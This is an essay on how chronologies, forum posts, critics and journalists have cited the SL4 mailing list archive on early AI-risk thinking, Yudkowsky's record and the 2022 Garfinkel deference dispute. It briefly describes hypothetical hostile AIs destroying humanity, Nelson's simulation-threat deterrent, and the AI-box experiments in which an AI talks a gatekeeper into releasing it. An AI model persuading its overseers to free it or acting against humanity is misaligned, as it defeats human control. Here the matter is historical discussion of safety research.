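In his update of 30 April 2003, Yudkowsky asked for an executive director and programmers, and said he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on the "underlying theory and specific human practice of rationality". Timelines presumes that this project became the Sequences, the long series of blog essays he finished in April 2009. The update is good evidence that he saw writing about rationality as a recruiting tool more than three years before the blog Overcoming Bias began, but it can't show that he still had that purpose when he wrote the essays.

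The director he had asked for, Tyler Emerson, took up the post in March 2004. In the bulletin of 18 May, Emerson listed donations that come to about $9,200 for two months, if each monthly donor paid twice. One donor, Edwin Evans, gave $7,000 of that. The appeal for Yudkowsky's salary had one matching pledge so far, for $2,000. The bulletin named Emerson, Yudkowsky and an advocacy director, who was also one of the nine volunteers thanked in it. It also included a request for help with a website criticising Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, in time for the July release of the film *I, Robot*.

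The Institute aimed to build the world's first artificial general intelligence with these means. According to the bulletin, the design was "close to completion", but "a great deal of work" remained on the theory of Friendliness. The Institute's policy was not to start a project that might threaten humanity's existence until it had proof that the net result would be good for everyone. This was the opposite of Goertzel's plan to learn from experiments. Yet by 2008 Goertzel was the Institute's research director, and the Institute was helping to fund OpenCog, an AI project that used code from his company Novamente.

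The bulletin's claims of progress need more caution than its names and sums, because it was an appeal for money and recruits. It reported "strong progress" towards a formal theory of Friendliness. Two years later Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in "Creating Friendly AI" that he would still call correct, except perhaps a piece of standard mathematics, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

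### Nelson's threat and Wei Dai's threads

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed a way to deter a hostile AI from destroying humanity. People would publicly promise that, if a Friendly AI arose instead, they would ask it to simulate the hostile AI that might have existed. The simulated AI would have the same goals and observations as the real one. If it tried to destroy humanity, they would switch it off before it reached its goal, and if it refrained, they would let it reach that goal. A real hostile AI that read the promise couldn't be sure whether it was real or simulated, and might spare humanity to be safe. Nelson also offered a second promise, to ask the Friendly AI which threat would have worked best and then act as if he had made that threat.

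Nelson called this a possible last line of defence. In the blog post *Things that could go wrong* (9 December 2007), he pointed out that an AI might destroy the world before it considered that it was in a simulation, or might not reason in the ideal way the threat assumed. It might also rewrite itself to ignore threats before it learned of any. Even if the scheme worked, Friendly AI would have to be a real possibility, because otherwise nobody could carry out the promise.

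Wei Dai started a thread called "escape from simulation" in March 2004. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* on Timelines lists fourteen threads that he began on SL4 between 2002 and 2008, but not his replies in other people's threads. The first was "supergoal stability", where Yudkowsky answered Goertzel. Others were "moral symmetry" (31 December 2002), "'friendly' humans?" (31 December 2003) and "SIAI's direction" (23 October 2004). In 2005 he turned to uncertainty in mathematics, and in July 2008 he began "prove your source code" and "trade or merge?" within two days of each other. In 2009 he was posting on LessWrong instead, where in August he introduced what became known as updateless decision theory.

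## How later writers have used the archive

Later writers have mostly used the SL4 archive to establish dates. Writers who make larger claims about the list, such as who was right in its debates or what it led to, tend to rely on memory, memoirs or later essays, even when a dated message would have been better evidence.

### Chronologies

The MIRI chronology on Timelines, whose first version Issa Rice wrote, has more than 260 notes. Nine link to the SL4 website, all for entries between 2000 and 2005. Three of these link to single messages, which support their entries well because an announcement is about the best evidence of a date there can be. On 7 April 2002 Yudkowsky announced a draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a paper on the design of a general AI. On 30 April 2003 he posted his update on the Institute, and on 7 April 2004 Emerson named Michael Anissimov as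 advocacy director. The chronology leaves open whether Anissimov then stayed at the Institute. According to a later list of the Institute's accomplishments, it hired him as media director in early 2009, so he had either left in between or only changed jobs.

The notes for the three AI-box experiments are weaker, because each leads to an index of threads instead of a message. An index shows each message's author, date and subject. That may be enough to confirm the date, but to confirm the result, "The AI is released", the reader still has to find the gatekeeper's own message.

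The weakest of the nine notes is the one for the end of Flare, a programming language that the Institute began developing in 2001 to help build an AI. The chronology says Flare was cancelled in 2003, but cites an SL4 Wiki page dated 14 September 2007. Anyone could have written the wiki's sentence from memory four years later. A list message from 2003 would settle the date.

The chronology cites the archive's date index and the list's home page as sources for SL4's first email. The index can show only the earliest surviving message. Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* repeats the entry word for word, so it shouldn't count as an independent source.

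The chronology uses very little of the archive. It has three entries for 2003, when SL4 carried perhaps 1,900 messages, and only one cites a message. Its to-do list still includes the question "who is Tyler Emerson?"

The Timelines list of Wei Dai's publications mostly leaves out his replies, so its compiler says it will "probably miss some substantive posts." The fourteen SL4 threads it includes are therefore good evidence of when he raised certain subjects, but not of how active he was. It lists no SL4 threads between 11 September 2005 and 1 November 2007. Dai may have lost interest during that time, or he may have posted only replies.

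The compiler made an exception for a reply that Dai sent to another list in January 1999, because it seems to be where he first proposed an idea that others later named UDASSA. The compiler made no exception for any of Dai's replies on SL4, and nobody will know whether any of them deserves one until someone reads them.

### An insider's history

Luke Muehlhauser published a history of thinking about AI risk on LessWrong in 2012, while he was running the Institute. He admitted that he gave Yudkowsky more space than Robin Hanson or Nick Bostrom because he and Yudkowsky worked together. He treated SL4 and the Extropians list as one conversation and named Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Goertzel among its early participants, so a reader can't tell who wrote on which list.

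Muehlhauser's main claim about the lists is that their members discussed three proposals long before academics published on them. These were Friendly AI, "Oracle AI", which would only answer questions, and "Nanny AI", which would hold back the Singularity until people understood it better. But he cited the academic publications, from 2008 and 2012, which can't show what list members had discussed earlier. Many SL4 messages confirm the claim for Friendly AI, but the claims about Oracle AI and Nanny AI still need messages to support them.

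He also estimated that such discussions, across both lists and several later sites, took "hundreds of thousands of man-hours". At an hour per message, SL4 would account for about 21,000 of them. If his estimate is right, most of the hours must have come from the other sites or from people reading.

When Muehlhauser wrote about Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI", he quoted Goertzel's praise from April 2001 but didn't mention the objection Goertzel sent to SL4 eleven months later, that the goal system at the centre of the design might fail. Muehlhauser did criticise the book himself, calling it disorganised and complaining that it cited hardly any earlier work.

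The tone bothered some of the first readers. One laughed out loud on reaching the section on Yudkowsky, which begins with his test scores as a child, and another said the piece read like a high school history textbook. A third objected to the claim that an Institute mailing list had some of the "most advanced" work on decision theory in the world. The phrase is now "most interesting", so Muehlhauser evidently revised it, and the comments are worth reading before quoting the history.

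### The 2022 dispute over Yudkowsky's record

The most thorough debate about Yudkowsky's early work began on 19 June 2022, when Garfinkel (2022) posted *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Garfinkel argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. By then Yudkowsky was saying misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone.

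Garfinkel based his case on Yudkowsky's past predictions. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would probably lead to human extinction. In 2001 he expected his team's AI to surpass humans "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel also cited the boastful documentation for Flare and a 2008 debate in which Yudkowsky imagined a small team building a world-changing AI in a basement.

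Garfinkel quotes no SL4 message for any of this. His closest source is "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer", which he uses to show that Yudkowsky thought a very small team could build a general AI. The passage supports this, but with a hedge, since it says that a better theory meant the project "may be able to get by with fewer people". Garfinkel dates this view to 2005 at the latest. The archive suggests an earlier date, because Emerson's bulletin linked to an SL4 Wiki page with this title in May 2004, though the wording may have changed afterwards.

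The same bulletin would have been better evidence for Garfinkel because it firmly dates the Institute's claim that its AI design was "close to completion". A fair account of how confident Yudkowsky was also needs the opposing evidence that he admitted to Hibbard in May 2003 that "Creating Friendly AI" was incomplete.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked", admitted that he had not read one of the technical papers he discussed and had not properly read another, and put the chance that he would want to correct something at about 50%. He later explained that he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions a few years earlier, and had then picked the examples that came to mind first. He had wanted to argue that some dramatic belief guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage, but dropped the idea because his sample was probably biased. He regretted leaving this out of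 the post. Examples that come to mind first are likely to be the most striking, so they can show that Yudkowsky made bold errors but not how often he was wrong.

One reader objected that the neutral title hid a list of purely negative examples. Richard Ngo, who had asked for a readable copy of SL4 the year before, went further and argued that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that Garfinkel's method favours people who say little. This applies especially to a mailing list, which hundreds of people can read without ever putting an error on record, while Yudkowsky wrote constantly. Ngo's argument supports comparing Yudkowsky with others who made predictions, but it doesn't excuse his predictions.

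Gwern Branwen, who had followed Yudkowsky's work on SL4 since about 2003 and had proposed closing the list in 2011, defended Yudkowsky from memory. As he remembered it, Yudkowsky had never said that neural networks or evolutionary methods couldn't produce a powerful AI, only that they would be extremely dangerous if they did. He also remembered many members who thought any AI would automatically be friendly, because human values were something like a law of physics. He expected readers to ask for a citation but gave none. Garfinkel said he was inclined to trust Branwen's impression of Yudkowsky's views over his own, and asked for links.

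The archive supports some of this. Yudkowsky's objections to Hibbard fit the first memory, since he thought an AI trained by reward might work well until it became powerful enough to do harm. The second is harder to confirm from the best-known threads. Goertzel came fairly close to it in October 2000, when he wasn't very worried about AIs turning evil from motives of their own. Hibbard certainly didn't hold it, because he thought unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe. If many members held this view, they were probably less prominent ones, and finding them would require searching the archive. Branwen is also a limited witness, because he recalled finding Flare ludicrous "at the time" but began following Yudkowsky in about the year that the project ended.

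The best use of an old mailing list in the dispute came from another commenter, who quoted the Extropians list. Branwen had described Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as Yudkowsky's ideas with "the serial numbers filed off". The commenter answered with a message from Bostrom to Yudkowsky dated 6 December 1998. In the quoted lines, Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality, and Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally. The message shows Bostrom explaining the point to Yudkowsky, though it doesn't prove that he was the first to think of it.

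Hindsight is harder to remove than selective quotation, because only old predictions have had time to fail and anyone checking a record has to use early texts. Garfinkel also judged Yudkowsky's technical papers partly by whether later AI research built on them, which nobody could have known in 2002. A fairer test is whether people raised good objections at the time. They did for the goal system in "Creating Friendly AI", for example in Goertzel's message of March 2002. The place to look for objections to the belief that a small team would succeed by about 2010 is SL4 between 2001 and 2004.

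### Yudkowsky on his own early work

Other writers have used Yudkowsky's later accounts of his mistakes as a source. Timelines places his "coming of age" between 2000 and 2003, including a "naturalistic awakening" in which he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. For this it cites an essay of his on LessWrong, a page on that site's wiki and a reader's comment, but no messages from the time.

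The messages show that Bostrom had put the idea to Yudkowsky in 1998, so the awakening must mark when Yudkowsky accepted it, not when he first heard it. By December 2002 he was telling Hibbard that an AI would protect whatever goals it had, including mistaken ones. The memoir's dates are compatible with both messages, but a historian who relied on the memoir alone would miss the four years between Yudkowsky hearing the argument and using it against someone else.

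He also began calling his writings out of date long before anyone used them against him. He published "The Plan to Singularity" on 1 January 2000 and marked large parts of it obsolete on 1 September, because the Institute had been founded and his new paper on seed AI had led to "fundamental shifts in AI strategy". In "Collective Volition" he joked that the text was current as of May 2004 and would not be badly obsolete until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight.

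Yudkowsky later disavowed all his work from before 2003. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky's essays on that period explain why he took so long to become seriously worried about AI, and the main fault he found in his early plans was that they ignored how hard and how important it was to make an AI safe. Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had not dealt with his failed forecasts in the same way. Garfinkel's account of the essays' purpose seems fair. Both writers give incomplete lists of Yudkowsky's errors. Yudkowsky chose the ones that explain how he reached his present view, while Garfinkel chose the ones that cast doubt on it.

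A cut-off at 2003 is also too crude for the SL4 messages. It includes the December 2002 exchange with Hibbard, whose central argument Yudkowsky did not abandon, and leaves out the Institute's optimistic bulletin of May 2004. His verdict on "Creating Friendly AI" in June 2006 is more useful, because he judged the book's proposals separately from its criticisms of other methods. A disavowal shows what he stopped believing, but anyone who wants to know what he believed in 2001 still has to read what he wrote then.

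### Critics

RationalWiki, a wiki run by sceptics, cites SL4 once in its article *LessWrong*, for the claim that LessWrong drew most of its first users from groups interested in transhumanism, including SL4, the Extropians list and the blog Overcoming Bias. The SL4 archive can show that some people, such as Dai and Yudkowsky, wrote in both places, but it would take a survey of LessWrong's users to show that such people were the majority.

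The wiki's article on *Eliezer Yudkowsky* treats the AI-box experiments with suspicion. It says he "claims to have tested" whether an AI could talk its way out, and describes the unpublished transcripts as the start of a pattern. He did withhold them, but he explained why within days of the second experiment.

RationalWiki also preserves Yudkowsky's own complaint about selective quotation. A critic had asked how to stop LessWrong members from harassing him. Yudkowsky offered to start afresh if the critic put a notice on all his blog posts saying, among other things, that anybody can be "made to look terrible" by collecting quotes one-sidedly. According to RationalWiki, most of those posts didn't mention Yudkowsky. His complaint about the method is nonetheless correct, and it applies to admirers too. They could use the same archive to make him look uncannily foresighted by leaving out Flare.

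Hibbard's web pages are unusual because he took part in the argument and reproduced whole messages. The full messages are far more useful than the few lines a critic might quote, though Hibbard also chose what to copy. The passage about democracy shows that Yudkowsky distrusted Congress with decisions about AI, but Hibbard's view that it also shows contempt for the public is his interpretation.

### Journalists and popular historians

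Popular histories usually begin with the Extropians. In *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, Evans introduces a "teenage supergenius" who joined a mailing list in the nineties, before SL4 existed. He then summarizes the path from there, "via Harry Potter", to today's effective altruism and AI risk movements. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) collects the seven chapters with updates and traces cryptocurrency to the same list. A history that covers all of these movements has to start before SL4. But Evans's summary skips from the nineties to the Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky began publishing in 2010, omitting the years in which Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI.

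Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* compares the Extropians' list of about 100 people to fifth-century Athens. It says that Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Dai, Julian Assange and others on the list developed a worldview together, but a membership list can't support that claim. Even on SL4, whose name committed people to a shared view of the future, Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued for more than three years without agreeing on what to build.

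The journalist Cade Metz relied on interviews for his book about this community. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, one of the people he interviewed recalls being amazed that Yudkowsky had set out in the early 2000s to create a community alert to the dangers of AI, and had done it. RationalWiki makes a less friendly version of the claim, that LessWrong stressed rationality to attract people who would otherwise doubt its ideas about AI.

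In his SL4 update of April 2003, Yudkowsky hoped to attract programmers with a book on rationality. That doesn't mean he already had a community in mind, and people writing after the community succeeded are likely to see more of a plan than there was.

### A count of the citations

Seven works contain references that lead, or appear to lead, to the SL4 site: three chronologies on Timelines, Yudkowsky's web page on the AI-box experiment, a forum thread in which Eclipse Phase players discuss that experiment, Garfinkel's post, and RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The table counts each link, note or listed thread once.

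| Part of the SL4 site | References | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| AI-box threads, 2002 and 2005 | 11 | Yudkowsky's page (7), Timelines (3), Eclipse Phase forum (1) |
| First message and home page | 4 | Timelines (2), Timelines (2) |
| "Levels of Organization" draft, 2002 | 1 | Timelines |
| Institute update, 2003 | 1 | Timelines |
| Anissimov's appointment, 2004 | 1 | Timelines |
| Fourteen threads begun by Wei Dai, including "supergoal stability" | 1 each | Timelines |
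| SL4 Wiki page on Flare | 1 | Timelines |
| SL4 Wiki page for seed AI programmers | 1 | Garfinkel |
| The list in general | 1 | RationalWiki |

The AI-box threads rank first with eleven references, but seven of those references are by Yudkowsky himself. Of all 35 references, 25 come from Timelines, fourteen of them because its compiler chose to list the threads that one man started. The sample also leaves out printed books, including Tom Chivers's of 2019, and the academic studies and press profiles of 2025 and 2026. The ranking therefore holds only within these seven works and can't serve as the "best of SL4" list that somebody wished for in 2011. The dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky is absent from it because later writers can read and cite Hibbard's own copies without going to SL4.
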